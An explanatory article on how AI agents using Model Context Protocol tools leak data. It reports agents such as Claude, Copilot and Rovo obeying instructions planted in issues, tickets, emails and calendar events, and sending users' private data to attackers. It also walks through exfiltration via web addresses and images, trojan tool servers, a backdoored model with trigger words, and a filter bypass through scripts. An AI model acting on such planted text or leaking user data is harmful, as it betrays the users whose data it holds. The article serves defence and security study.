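# Data leaks from combined tools and impersonation of trusted tools in AI agents

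## How does an AI agent get its tools, and what does it know about them?

An AI agent is a language model that can act through tools. A tool is a function, such as a file reader, a mail client or a web fetcher, that the model can call through surrounding software. Many agents use tools from several suppliers at once, which creates two security problems. Tools that are harmless alone can leak private data when combined, and a lookalike tool can receive calls that the user meant for a trusted one. Both problems arise from how an agent gets its tools and how little information the model has about them.

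### One request, step by step

A language model only produces text, so another program has to open files and contact websites for it. This program, called the host, runs the model, shows it the available tools and carries out the tool calls it generates. Desktop chat applications and coding assistants can both be hosts.

Suppose a user asks the agent for help preparing for a meeting. The example comes from the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026), and the request may need calls to a calendar, to Slack, to email and to Google Drive. It runs roughly like this:

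1. The host collects a definition of every available tool. Each definition has a name, a description in ordinary language and a list of the inputs the tool accepts. Together these make up the tool metadata.
2. The host puts the definitions into the text that the model reads, next to the application's own instructions and the user's request.
3. The model produces a short structured passage that names one tool and fills in its inputs, for instance a calendar search with tomorrow's date.
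4. The host runs the call, or passes it to the program that offers the tool.
5. The host adds the result to the same text and gives the whole of it back to the model, which either asks for another call or answers the user.

Even a single tool call therefore takes two requests to the model. In the weather example in Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, the first request includes the tool's definition, and the model responds with a call. The developer's code then looks up the weather and sends the result in a second request so that the model can reply. The meeting request repeats this loop several times, and each round adds to the text the model receives. When the model writes the inputs for a Drive search, that text may already include the user's emails.

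According to Anthropic's developer guide *Define tools*, the company's software builds a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) from the tool definitions and any system prompt the developer has written. The tool definitions come first, followed by the developer's instructions. A sentence in a tool's description therefore reaches the model in the same block of text as the developer's own rules.

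Those sentences also affect which tool the model chooses. Anthropic tells developers that detailed descriptions are "by far the most important factor in tool performance", and recommends at least three or four sentences on what the tool does, when to use it and when not to. By default, the model decides whether to call a tool and which one. On several of Anthropic's recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, developers cannot force the model to use a particular tool. They can still shorten the list of tools or add instructions, but the model makes the choice by reading the descriptions, so whoever writes a description has some influence over it.

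### The Model Context Protocol

In the simplest agents, one developer writes both the application and its tools. Most of the problems begin when the tools come from someone else. Since late 2024, agents have usually gotten such tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting host applications to tools. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) traces MCP to the summer of 2024, when David Soria Parra pitched the idea to Justin Spahr-Summers. Anthropic published the protocol on November 25, 2024, and the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, in December 2025.

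The standard reduced the number of connectors that had to be built. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of MCP security, describes the earlier situation as an M × N problem, in which each of M model providers needed its own connector for each of N data sources. Ten providers and fifty sources would need 500 connectors. If all of them support one standard, sixty implementations are enough.

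MCP has three kinds of participant: hosts, tool servers and clients. Model Context Protocol documentation names Claude Code and Claude Desktop as examples of hosts. A tool server is a program that offers tools, and it may run on the user's own machine or somewhere on the internet. The host creates a separate client to talk to each server. The client requests a list of tools from its server, and the server replies with the metadata. To use a tool, the client sends the server the tool's name and the inputs that the model wrote. The list can change over time, but the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog describes a July 2026 revision that lets hosts store it and reuse it for a while.

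Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) includes the design principle that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. The host keeps the full history and controls whatever passes between servers. This protects data because a calendar server, for example, has no connection through which to query the mail server.

But the host also combines material from all its clients for the model. Gaire and colleagues describe the client side as presenting a unified list of tools from many servers, and note that in many implementations context, metadata and executable instructions sit side by side "without strong isolation". A server that cannot see inside another can still supply text that the model reads while the other server's tools are available. The model can also copy what one server returned into a call to another, so data can pass between servers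 that MCP keeps separate.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Language models, unlike most software, have no mechanism for separating instructions from data. A well-built database application sends its command and the user's data separately, so the database engine never treats the data as a command, whatever words it contains. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process marks some tokens as instructions and others as data. The system prompt, the tool descriptions, the user's question and a web page the agent has just fetched all reach the model as one sequence.

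Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in content the model reads, which the model then follows as if it were an instruction from the user. David C describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs against a job's requirements, and a candidate whose CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve it. The attack is called indirect when, as here, the attacker has no access to the system and only writes something that the system later processes. Anyone who can email the user or edit a page the agent will visit can try it.

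In the recruiter's case, the damage is one undeserved interview, but an injection can do more harm when the agent has tools. According to David C, the possible harm is the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to those tools. For the agent preparing a meeting, that means access to the user's calendar, messages, mail and documents.

An older security term for a program in this position is "confused deputy", meaning a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators had given it permission to write there. The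 company's billing records were in the same directory. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records because it had permission to write to that directory.

The code had been correct until the operators added the extra permission, so Hardy did not blame it. The compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the operators, and had no way to specify which one applied when it opened a file. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. A user would then have to supply a capability for the output file, and knowing the billing file's name would not be enough to make the compiler write to it.

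An agent has the same structure as Hardy's compiler, but any sentence in any document can mislead it, not just a file name. It holds the user's authority over mail and files, and it reads text from anyone who can write to the user. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as programmers fixed the equivalent flaw in databases. This is a judgement based on how current models work, not a proof. Training a model to give instructions priority, or marking external text as data, makes attacks less likely to succeed but doesn't create the missing boundary between instructions and data.

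Attackers often want a confused agent to exfiltrate data, which means moving it out of the environment where it was meant to stay. This can happen without a break-in, because the model writes the inputs to every tool call and the tool may send them elsewhere. A tool that can send data to a place an outsider can read is an outgoing tool. The Model Context Protocol specification advises hosts to show the user a tool's inputs before the call goes to the server, to prevent "malicious or accidental data exfiltration". Accidental exfiltration can occur when a model puts private data into the wrong call, even if there is no attacker.

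### What the model can know about a tool

The model normally sees a tool's metadata and, after a call, its result, but not its code. The server supplies both the metadata and the result, though the host can add information, such as a prefix showing which server the tool came from. If a description offers a weather lookup, the model cannot independently check whether the server looks up the weather at all, or whether it also keeps a copy of every query.

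MCP lets servers attach labels, called annotations, that describe a tool's behaviour. One of them marks a tool as read-only, meaning that it changes nothing. But a server can declare a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway, as the maintainers acknowledged in March on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog. When annotations were still a proposal, Spahr-Summers asked what a client could do with a label it had no reason to trust. As a compromise, MCP calls every annotation a hint and requires clients to treat it as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server. Clients must then decide which servers to trust, and according to the maintainers, most treat installing a server as trusting it.

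A tool's name is not enough to identify it either. The Model Context Protocol specification calls for names to be unique only within one server, so two servers can each offer a tool called "search". The servers may even give the same name for themselves.

Servers are supplying more text. According to Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026), servers can now provide skills alongside their tools, a feature in public beta. A skill is a package of instructions for one kind of task, which the model loads when it needs them. Skills are useful for the same reason as good tool descriptions, and they give the server's author more room to write instructions for the model.

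### How far the problems reach

These details matter more because MCP is widely used. Soria Parra and Delimarsky count more than 700 million downloads of its software development kits in the 30 days to November 23, 2026, up from more than 90 million in November 2025. Total downloads have passed 5 billion, with over 4.5 billion of those in the past year. Downloads are a poor measure of how many people use MCP, since automated systems repeatedly fetch the same package. But the Agentic AI Foundation also reports growth in actual use, with MCP tool calls from ChatGPT users reaching 98 times their January level by August 2026, though it gives no absolute number.

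The Model Context Protocol (MCP) did not create either problem. Security researchers were already discussing prompt injection in 2022, two years before MCP existed. MCP's maintainers point out that a single injected instruction can make an agent with unrestricted command-line access leak data, whether that access came through MCP or was built into the host. They say that MCP makes tools easier to combine, and that users routinely combine tools from several servers in one session. Confusion over tool names is not specific to MCP either. Anthropic advises all developers whose tools span several services, whether or not they use MCP, to start each tool's name with the service's name so that the model can tell the tools apart.

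The two problems have been discussed together since April 2025, when MCP was less than five months old and its documentation site listed 28 clients and 20 example servers. Schulz, Martin and colleagues (2025) warned in *MCP*, an analysis from the security company HiddenLayer, that attackers could combine several tools to leak files and that lookalike tools could "silently replace trusted ones". They demonstrated the first problem with a tax document and the second with a tool for uploading code to GitHub. They also judged that sixteen of the twenty reference servers from MCP's own developers could bring an indirect prompt injection into the host. HiddenLayer sells protection against such attacks, so it has a commercial interest in phrases like "ticking time bombs", but the weaknesses it described follow from the design set out above.

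Schulz and colleagues called the lookalike problem "typosquatting", after the practice of registering misspelled versions of well-known web addresses. The term fits their case loosely, because the two tools had exactly the same name, which is a name collision. A check on the tool's identity could in principle catch a name collision, because the call goes to the wrong tool. That check would not catch a data leak through a combination of harmless tools, since every one of them may be genuine and working as described.

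## How can tools that are safe alone leak data together?

This kind of leak needs three things in one agent: a tool that reads private data, a channel that brings in an outsider's text, and a tool that sends data out. All three are common, because people want help with their mail and files, most office work involves other people's documents, and an assistant that can't send anything is less useful. If the outsider's text contains a prompt injection, the model may call the tool that reads private data and copy the result into the inputs of the outgoing tool, which sends the user's data to a stranger.

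Simon Willison, the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", calls this combination the lethal trifecta. Its three parts are access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could be used to steal data (Willison, 2025, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*). An inbox counts as both private data and untrusted content, since anyone who knows the email address can write to it. External communication includes any tool that can make a web request, even one that only loads an image. If the model writes a password into the web address it requests, whoever runs the site can read the password in the site's records, even if the page doesn't exist. The model can also leak the password by putting it in a link, if the user clicks on it.

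The danger therefore depends on which tools are combined. On the Model Context Protocol blog, the maintainers call the risk "a property of the session, not of any single server", and give the example of a tool that searches a user's email. If the agent's only other tool is a calculator, the email tool can expose it to a malicious message, but the agent has no way to send anything out. If the agent also has a tool that posts to a public website, the same email tool, with its code unchanged, can supply the data for a leak. A security team that reviews tools one at a time could reasonably approve both.

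It is also unclear who should fix such a leak. Willison lists more than a dozen cases in commercial products and says that the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the outgoing path. A vendor can do that inside its own product, but when a user connects one supplier's mail server and another's web fetcher to the same agent, neither supplier controls the combination.

### The tax document

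Schulz and colleagues needed only two tool servers for their demonstration, both from MCP's own collection of examples. The fetch server downloads web pages, and the filesystem server lists, reads and writes files on the user's computer. The host was Claude Desktop. The user made an ordinary request for help reviewing a tax document, but an attacker had hidden instructions in it.

1. Claude used fetch to download the document and filesystem to store it in the right place. Claude Desktop asked for permission to use the tools, and the user agreed, because the task required them.
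2. Claude read the document, including the hidden instructions.
3. Following those instructions, Claude used the filesystem tools to collect data from the user's files.
4. Claude sent the data to an address that the attacker controlled, by encoding it in the web address of the request.

Files from the user's desktop leaked without the attacker running any code or Claude Desktop asking for further permission. At the time, Claude Desktop asked for permission only the first time the model called a tool in a chat, then applied the answer to later calls. The user had already approved a download and some file access, and those approvals also allowed the theft.

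The attacker could also predict that consent, because anyone who asks an agent to review a document from the web has to let it download things and look at files. The same task exposes the agent to the malicious text and gives it the permissions required for the attack. Schulz and colleagues published a single recorded demonstration of this from the spring of 2025, with no success rate. It shows that the attack is possible without a bug in either server.

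Only two servers were needed because fetch both brought in the attacker's text and sent the files out. The second role is easy to overlook because a web fetcher seems like a tool for reading. One server can also fill all three roles. Willison's example is GitHub's official MCP server, which could read public posts from strangers, read private code and publish text where others could see it.

### Counting the routes

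Suppose an agent has three tools that read private data (a file reader, a contact list and a customer database), two that bring in untrusted text (a web search and a reader for a public forum) and two that send messages out (email and chat). For simplicity, assume each tool fills only one role. A complete route needs one tool of each kind, so there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 complete routes.

If the user installs a third outgoing tool, there are 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 routes. The new tool may be as trustworthy as the other two, but it adds six routes because it combines with every existing pair of a private-data tool and a source of outside text. With only the original two outgoing tools, removing one would leave six routes, and removing both would leave none. The user could also reach zero by removing every private-data tool or every source of outside text, but those are often the reason for having the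 agent.

An attacker needs only one route, so reducing the number of routes from twelve to six matters much less than reducing it from one to zero. A count of zero is reliable only if the tools are labeled correctly. In the tax-document session, someone who listed fetch as an input and forgot that it could also send data would find no outgoing tool, and therefore no routes. Listing fetch as both gives one private-data tool, one input and one outgoing tool, which form the single route that Schulz and colleagues used.

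The count also gives every route the same weight, though some are much harder to exploit than others. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain* (first released as *Mind Your Server*), tested ten routes through real MCP tools. They published pages or messages containing malicious instructions, had a user of the coding assistant Cursor make a routine request that brought the text in, and checked whether private data reached the attacker's destination. They ran each route ten times, with Cursor set to carry out tool calls without asking the user. Nine of the ten routes leaked data at least once, but only 36 of the 100 runs did. The route from a web fetcher through a file reader to Gmail worked eight times out of ten, while one from a web scraper through a project-planning board to a tool for naming music folders never worked. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference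 to how naturally the tools belong together, since it is hard to induce a model to put someone's work plans into a music tool.

The choice of model mattered even more. The same team tested the fetcher, file reader and Gmail route with seven model settings in five hosts, using three styles of malicious text. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaked nothing in 75 runs each, while DeepSeek-R1 leaked data in 45 of 60 runs and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 53 of 75. These are models from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But the team didn't tune its text to any particular model, so the zeros are evidence of resistance only to these three styles of attack, and a determined attacker would try others.

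Combined tools can do harm even if none of them can send data out. Willison (2025) describes a labelling scheme by Tim Kellogg that marks a tool red if it exposes the agent to untrusted instructions and blue if it can take a critical action, meaning anything the user wouldn't want an attacker to trigger. Deleting files would qualify, even if no data left the machine. Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, give an example with two tools on one server. One writes files, and the other runs commands but rejects any that contain a forbidden word, such as the command for deleting files. An attacker can have the first tool write the forbidden command into a script and the second tool run the script. The script isn't rejected because the check covers only the command used to run it, not its contents.

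Data can also leak when no outsider is involved. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MCPHunt*, gave five models ordinary tasks with eight honest tool servers. They planted fake passwords and access keys in the files and databases, then searched the models' later tool calls for those exact strings. Some tasks, such as writing a summary, a report or a script, could be done without including the secrets. In 11.5% to 41.3% of these runs, depending on the model, the agent still copied them across a boundary. For GPT-5.4, the rate ranged from zero to 74.4% depending on the type of data flow, and flows out of a web browser were among the worst. Revised prompts brought the rate as low as 0.3%, but generic reminders did little.

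Most of these copies would not count as leaks to an outsider. For example, an access key copied from a settings file into a report is still on the company's computer. But anyone who emails the report will also send the key, and a count of attack routes would not have shown this risk.

### Instructions from a server or from the model

In the tax-document case, the malicious text was in something the user asked the agent to read, but a tool server can also supply it. In *Trivial Trojans*, Croce and South (2025) show how little this takes. They built a weather server by adding fewer than 25 lines of code to the example in the official MCP documentation. They added a tool that sent data to a free web service, which displays whatever it receives, and a prompt template, which is a set of ready-made instructions that a server offers and the user can choose to run. The template promised personalised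 weather advice and included a plausible reason to check the user's bank balance: the right advice on a rainy day might depend on whether the user can afford a taxi.

They installed the server in Claude Desktop alongside a legitimate server for the bank Monzo, connected to one author's own account. When the author ran the weather template, Claude found the bank's balance tool, called it, and passed the balance to the weather server's outgoing tool with a location and a time. The balance, £1,469.36, appeared on the attacker's page. The setup took less than two hours and cost nothing.

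Claude followed the weather server's instructions and passed it the balance from the bank server. The weather server never contacted the bank server itself. For a user who already had the banking tool, installing the weather server added both missing parts of the trifecta, the instructions and a way to send data out.

Claude Desktop asked for approval before each call, including the one that sent the balance away. Croce and South assumed that a user would accept because the requests looked like part of the weather advice. Their experiment is good evidence that the attack can work, but it didn't test how many people would approve the calls. The attack also requires the victim to have a banking server with a valid login, and Monzo's expired after 30 hours. These limits make the attack less likely to succeed against a random person's bank account, but Croce and South point out that mail, calendar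 and file servers would be just as useful to an attacker.

The instructions can even be trained into the model. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) considers an attacker who further trains an open model and publishes it as a specialist assistant for some profession. People run it on their own machines with two tools, one that recalls what they have told the assistant before and one that searches the web. The extra training has given the model a backdoor, a hidden behavior triggered by certain ordinary words from the profession. When a question contains those words, the model looks up the user's stored details and sends them to the attacker's server in a web request that looks like a search. It also answers the question, so the user sees nothing odd.

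Zhang and Pei built such backdoors into three open models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, using assistants for livestreamers, carers of people with Alzheimer's disease, and students of AI. They tested them in a sandbox with invented personal data. Questions with the trigger words set off the full sequence of calls between 94.3% and 98.8% of the time. Ordinary questions did so at most 1.2% of the time, and at most 0.3% when the trigger needed two or more words. The altered models lost less than 1% of their score on MT-Bench, a standard test of conversation, so a buyer comparing test scores would have little reason to suspect them.

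Zhang and Pei also estimated that about 7.8 of ten personal details would leak after five turns of conversation if the attacker's server returned search results that prompt the user to reveal more. They combined success rates from separate tests, with no real users, and describe the estimate as an upper bound because it assumes the user keeps cooperating. If the conversation has only a one-in-four chance of continuing usefully for the attacker at each turn, the estimate falls below one detail.

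This agent can first leak data without encountering a malicious document or server, so filters that scan incoming text for injected instructions have nothing to detect. The attack still needs private data and a way to send it out. Zhang and Pei note that an agent with strict limits on its outgoing connections is much less exposed.

### How common are the ingredients?

Zhao and colleagues also measured how many public tools could play each part. They collected 1,360 MCP servers, containing 12,230 tools, from three directories. A language model sorted the tools by their descriptions and input lists, and people checked the results. They then ran the tools in a real host to confirm that the tools could do what their descriptions suggested.

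| Role | Confirmed tools | Share of all tools |
|---|---|---|
| Brings in outside text | 487 | 4.0% |
| Reads private data | 406 | 3.3% |
| Sends data out | 190 | 1.6% |
| At least one of these | 1,062 | 8.7% |

Nineteen tools filled more than one role, and two filled all three. One of those two runs any command the model writes, so it can download a page, read a file and upload that file.

Users install whole servers, most of which offer several tools, so the share of servers affected matters more than the 8.7% share of tools. At least one of these tools was present on 370 servers, or 27.2% of the total. Only two servers had all three ingredients, so a complete route will usually come from servers that the user has combined. Ten servers picked at random would together contain all three ingredients about one time in five. But users don't choose servers at random, and someone who wants an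 assistant for office work will tend to pick the mail, file and web tools that complete a route.

The counts are probably low. About 30% of the servers needed accounts or access tokens that the team struggled to obtain, and others depended on software that was hard to set up. Before running anything, the team had marked 5,666 tools as potentially risky, more than five times the number it confirmed. The count of outgoing tools looks especially low. Only six of the 487 tools that bring in outside text are also counted as outgoing tools, even though any fetcher that accepts an arbitrary web address can send data out, as Schulz and colleagues showed. Many hosts also have built-in web access or a command line, which a survey of servers doesn't include.

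Zha and colleagues took a larger sample, 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools, and searched each server's code for harmful sequences of up to four tools. Their software reported 27,123 possible flaws, of which 8,422 involved more than one tool. Many of these reports may be wrong or describe the same defect twice. To check them, the researchers drew 100 servers at random, in proportion to source and programming language, and tried to reproduce each reported flaw on an isolated machine. They confirmed 19 of the 20 multi-tool reports in this sample, spread over nine servers.

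Zha and colleagues then repeated the 19 confirmed attacks using only the last tool in each sequence, and none worked. This is the most direct evidence that the combination of tools can be the flaw, at least within a single server. It also helps explain why three existing scanners that examine tools one by one reported no multi-tool flaws on the same 100 servers. Nine servers in 100 is a far higher rate than Zhao and colleagues' two in 1,360, but Zha and colleagues counted any serious damage, such as running forbidden commands, while Zhao and colleagues looked for everything needed for a data leak.

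### Searching a set of tools for routes

If the danger comes from combining tools, no single action has to be malicious, so a scanner has to examine the whole set of tools. Invariant Labs (2025), the research division of the security company Snyk, published a method for this called toxic flow analysis. Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems* defines a toxic flow as a sequence of actions that leads from an attacker's instructions to sensitive data and then to a place where the data can escape.

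Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025) divides the method into two steps. The software first draws a graph of the agent's tools and the orders in which the model might use them. It labels each tool with properties such as how far to trust it, how sensitive its data is, and whether it could send data out. It then looks for sequences that would break security if the agent ran them, and scores each one. For the seven-tool agent described earlier, a search for the lethal trifecta should find the same twelve routes.

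In ordinary software, a programmer has written down which function calls which, so an analyst can follow the calls. An agent's model chooses the order while it runs, and Invariant Labs argues that a proper analysis must therefore consider every possible combination of tools. Ignoring order, seven tools have 128 possible combinations and thirty have more than a billion. That is too many to test by hand, but if each tool is labeled with its role, software can pick out the sets that contain all three roles.

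Invariant Labs released an early version of the method in July 2025 as part of MCP-scan, a program that checks the servers a user has installed for applications such as Cursor and Claude Desktop. The method can also use records of what agents did, which may reveal flows that the tool descriptions did not suggest. Neither announcement includes a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, and Snyk sells security software, so its description of the method as a "principled approach" is partly marketing. The idea is sound, and is the same as the route count described above, with more careful tracking.

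The scanner has the same weakness. It misses a route if a fetcher lacks an outgoing label, and a dishonest server can give its tools false descriptions. True alarms may be a bigger problem than false ones, because an agent that reads mail, browses the web and sends messages does have a complete route, and its owner probably wants all three abilities. The scanner can report the route, but blocking data from travelling along it requires a control that acts while the agent runs, such as a data-flow rule. A search for untrusted inputs would also miss Zhang and Pei's altered models, whose instructions don't come through any tool, unless it flagged every agent with both a private memory and an open connection to the web.

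## Where have combined tools leaked data in real products?

Researchers have made combined tools leak data in products from GitHub, Supabase, Microsoft and Atlassian, but nearly all the published cases are demonstrations, not attacks on real users. Of the six cases below, only the compromise of the coding tool Cline in February 2026 had known victims. The attacker obtained the company's publishing credentials, and Cline says no user data leaked.

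### GitHub's MCP server

GitHub stores software projects in public or private repositories. Its official MCP server gives an agent access to the user's repositories, including the private ones. Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository, so a stranger can write text that the agent will read. The agent can also open a pull request, a proposed change to the code, which everyone can see if the repository is public.

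Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test with a public repository for a Pac-Man game and several private repositories. The researchers filed a malicious issue in the public repository, then asked Claude Opus 4, running in Claude Desktop, to look at the repository's open issues. Claude followed the instructions in the malicious issue and read the private repositories. It then opened a pull request in the public repository that revealed the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

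The demonstration harmed nobody because the researchers used repositories they had set up for it. By default, Claude Desktop asked the user to confirm individual tool calls. Invariant Labs argues that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching the calls, but gives no figure.

According to Invariant Labs, the server's code had no flaw and GitHub could not fix the problem alone. That seems right, since the server is supposed to read issues, read private code and open pull requests. Invariant Labs proposed limiting an agent to one repository per session, a rule its own product can enforce. The rule would have stopped this leak, but it would also stop developers who have a good reason to work on two repositories at once.

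In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that its server would scan tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access credentials, free of charge. GitHub presents the scan partly as a protection against prompt injection, but it would probably have missed the demonstrated leak, because a salary or a plan to emigrate doesn't look like a credential.

### Supabase's database server

Supabase, a database platform for software developers, has an MCP server that lets an agent query a developer's database. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, summarizes an attack from the team General Analysis. In the attack, a developer asks the coding assistant Cursor to list the latest support tickets. The agent can read the whole database because it connects through an account exempt from row-level security, the rules that limit which rows each user can see. Customers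 write the tickets, so any customer can write text that the agent will read.

The malicious ticket contained instructions for the agent to fetch private data and write it into a text field that the attacker could see. The leak required only an ordinary database write, with no email or web request. Like the web fetcher in the tax-document case, a database is easy to overlook as a way to send data out.

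In September 2025, Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* stated that no customer had reported a leak through MCP. The company also objected that MCP does not bypass row-level security, which remains "fully enforced", but conceded that the server in this case had higher privileges. Both statements can be true, but row-level security doesn't protect data from an account that is exempt from it.

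Supabase was more candid about its other defenses, concluding that they reduced the risk without eliminating it. It had wrapped query results in warnings not to follow commands in the data, and had tested these warnings on weaker models, which are easier to fool. It had also experimented with classifiers, models that try to spot dangerous content.

The server also has a read-only mode, which would have prevented this leak by stopping the agent from writing to the ticket. Supabase now recommends using this mode by default, but the user still has to switch it on. It doesn't help if the agent has another tool that can send data out, such as email, and Supabase still considers prompt injection its main concern in read-only mode.

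Supabase's firmest advice is never to connect the server to production data, the live data of a working product, because an agent that sees only invented customer records cannot leak real ones. However, the people most exposed to this attack are the least likely to follow that advice. Supabase admits in its post that many people who build software by prompting an AI "are developing on production databases", with no separate copy for testing and no security team.

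### Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and documents, and an outsider can reach it by sending an email. Researchers at Aim Labs found EchoLeak, the best-known attack of this kind, which Ravia (2025) announced in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. "Zero-click" means the victim doesn't have to open a link or approve anything.

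Willison (2025) calls EchoLeak an extended variant of the familiar attack in which the model hides private data in a link. EchoLeak did not require the user to click. Reddy and Gujral report in *EchoLeak* that the attack also got past two of Microsoft's defenses, a classifier meant to detect injected prompts and a filter meant to remove links.

Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finished fixing it in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft said no attacker had used the flaw to reach customers' data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*.

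The same team, by then part of Cato Networks, published three more zero-click attacks on Copilot on December 3, 2026 (Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, gives the announcement). All three began with an email that the victim never opened. When the victim later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot retrieved the email along with other material and followed the instructions in it. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, describes the three ways out:

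| Exit | How the data left | Fixed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Code interpreter | Code got around the network restrictions of its sandbox and sent the data to an outside server | September 17 |
| Generated files | Copilot saved a document containing a link loaded with data, and the data left when Microsoft's background processing accessed the file | November 11 |
| Images | Copilot put the data in an image's web address, and Microsoft's Bing service passed it on when fetching the image | November 15 |

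Cato knows of no affected customers. Microsoft made all the fixes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The last fix came at least twelve weeks after Cato's reports, which ran from July 29 to August 20.

Every new ability in Copilot had created another way for data to leak. Microsoft could block each one once someone found it, but Faisal reports Cato's view that Copilot still could not reliably tell untrusted content from legitimate instructions, which was the underlying weakness.

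Another Copilot flaw, disclosed in June 2026, suggests how hard it is to block every route by which data can leave. The victim had to click a link, which made Copilot search for the victim's data and put it into outgoing requests. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* reports that Microsoft had fixed the flaw and that nobody had reported real attacks. ThaiCERT still advised administrators to look for abnormal connections to Bing's image service. Within weeks, Cato was reporting flaws to Microsoft again, including one that used Bing to fetch images.

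### Atlassian's Rovo

Rovo is an agent that works across Atlassian's products. It can read a company's tasks in Jira, its documents in Confluence, and data from any outside services the company has connected. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a demonstration in which a user found a guide to organizing a backlog of work, uploaded it to Rovo, and asked for help with some Jira tickets. The guide contained hidden instructions from an outsider.

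Rovo has a tool for opening web addresses. Following the instructions, Rovo added the contents of tickets and documents to an address on the attacker's website and opened that address without asking for approval. If the user later reopened the chat, it showed the suggested ticket changes but no trace of the leak.

The attack worked even with web search turned off for the whole organization. That setting disabled searching but left the tool for opening search results available, and Rovo's model could give that tool any address it wrote.

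PromptArmor describes no real victims. It reported the problem to Atlassian on May 23, and Atlassian replied with thanks and a case number. More than two months later, Rovo was still vulnerable and PromptArmor had heard nothing further, so it published its findings. The search setting looks like an ordinary defect that Atlassian could fix by removing both tools together, which would be easier than stopping prompt injection in general.

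### A calendar and a command runner

In the next case, the user did combine the tools. Claude Desktop Extensions are MCP servers that users can install with one click and that run with the user's full access to the computer. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* describes a user who had connected Claude to Google Calendar and installed Desktop Commander, an extension that can run programs.

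The outsider's calendar event, called "Task Management", contained plain instructions to download and run some code. The user asked Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it". Claude read the event, downloaded the code and ran it.

This demonstration ran code but leaked no data. The flaw could still lead to a leak, because a program with the user's full access can read files and stored passwords and send them anywhere. LayerX scored the flaw 10 out of 10 on CVSS, a standard severity scale for security flaws, and estimated that it exposed more than 10,000 active users and 50 extensions. These figures don't show how many people were attacked.

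LayerX worded the event plainly and hid nothing in it. If the user had written the same event as a reminder, running the code would have been a reasonable way to "take care of it". Claude mistakenly gave a stranger's event the same authority as one written by the user, and it could not have told from the text alone who had written the event.

Anthropic declined to change anything. In Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*, the company says the attack "falls outside our current threat model" because users choose which servers to run and what to permit. A spokesperson added that the victim must have installed the tools intentionally and "granted permission to run them without prompts". LayerX says the attack needed no confirmation. Both accounts can be true if the user had already turned the prompts off, but LayerX doesn't give the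 settings it used. The settings matter because a prompt showing the command would have given the user a chance to refuse.

### Cline's release system

Cline is an open-source coding assistant. On December 21, 2025, its developers set up a Claude-based AI agent to read and respond to new issues on the project's GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and the agent could run commands on the temporary machine it ran on.

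Security researcher Adnan Khan found the weakness and described it in *Clinejection*. The title of each issue went straight into the agent's prompt, so an attacker could put instructions in the title. In Khan's tests on a copy of the project, Claude followed these instructions every time.

The issue agent had no direct access to the credentials that Cline used to publish new versions. A separate nightly job had them, but the two jobs shared a cache, a store of files that GitHub keeps so that automated jobs can reuse them. An attacker who controlled the agent could replace files in the cache, wait for the nightly job to load them, and obtain the credentials. Because the cache connected the outsider's text in one program to the private data in another, a review of the agent's own tools and permissions could have missed the route.

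Khan reported this on January 1, 2026, tried several more times to reach the company, and published on February 9. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. But it deleted the wrong access token for npm, the service it uses to distribute its command-line program, and left the exposed one active.

On February 17, someone used that token to publish an unauthorized version. According to Cline's *Post-mortem*, the only change was that installing the program also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program that users had not asked for. The version stayed up for about eight hours. The security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Some of those may have been automated, but Microsoft noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations that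 day.

The harm was minor, mainly because the attacker chose a harmless program. The attacker could have used the same token to publish a version of Cline that stole its users' files.

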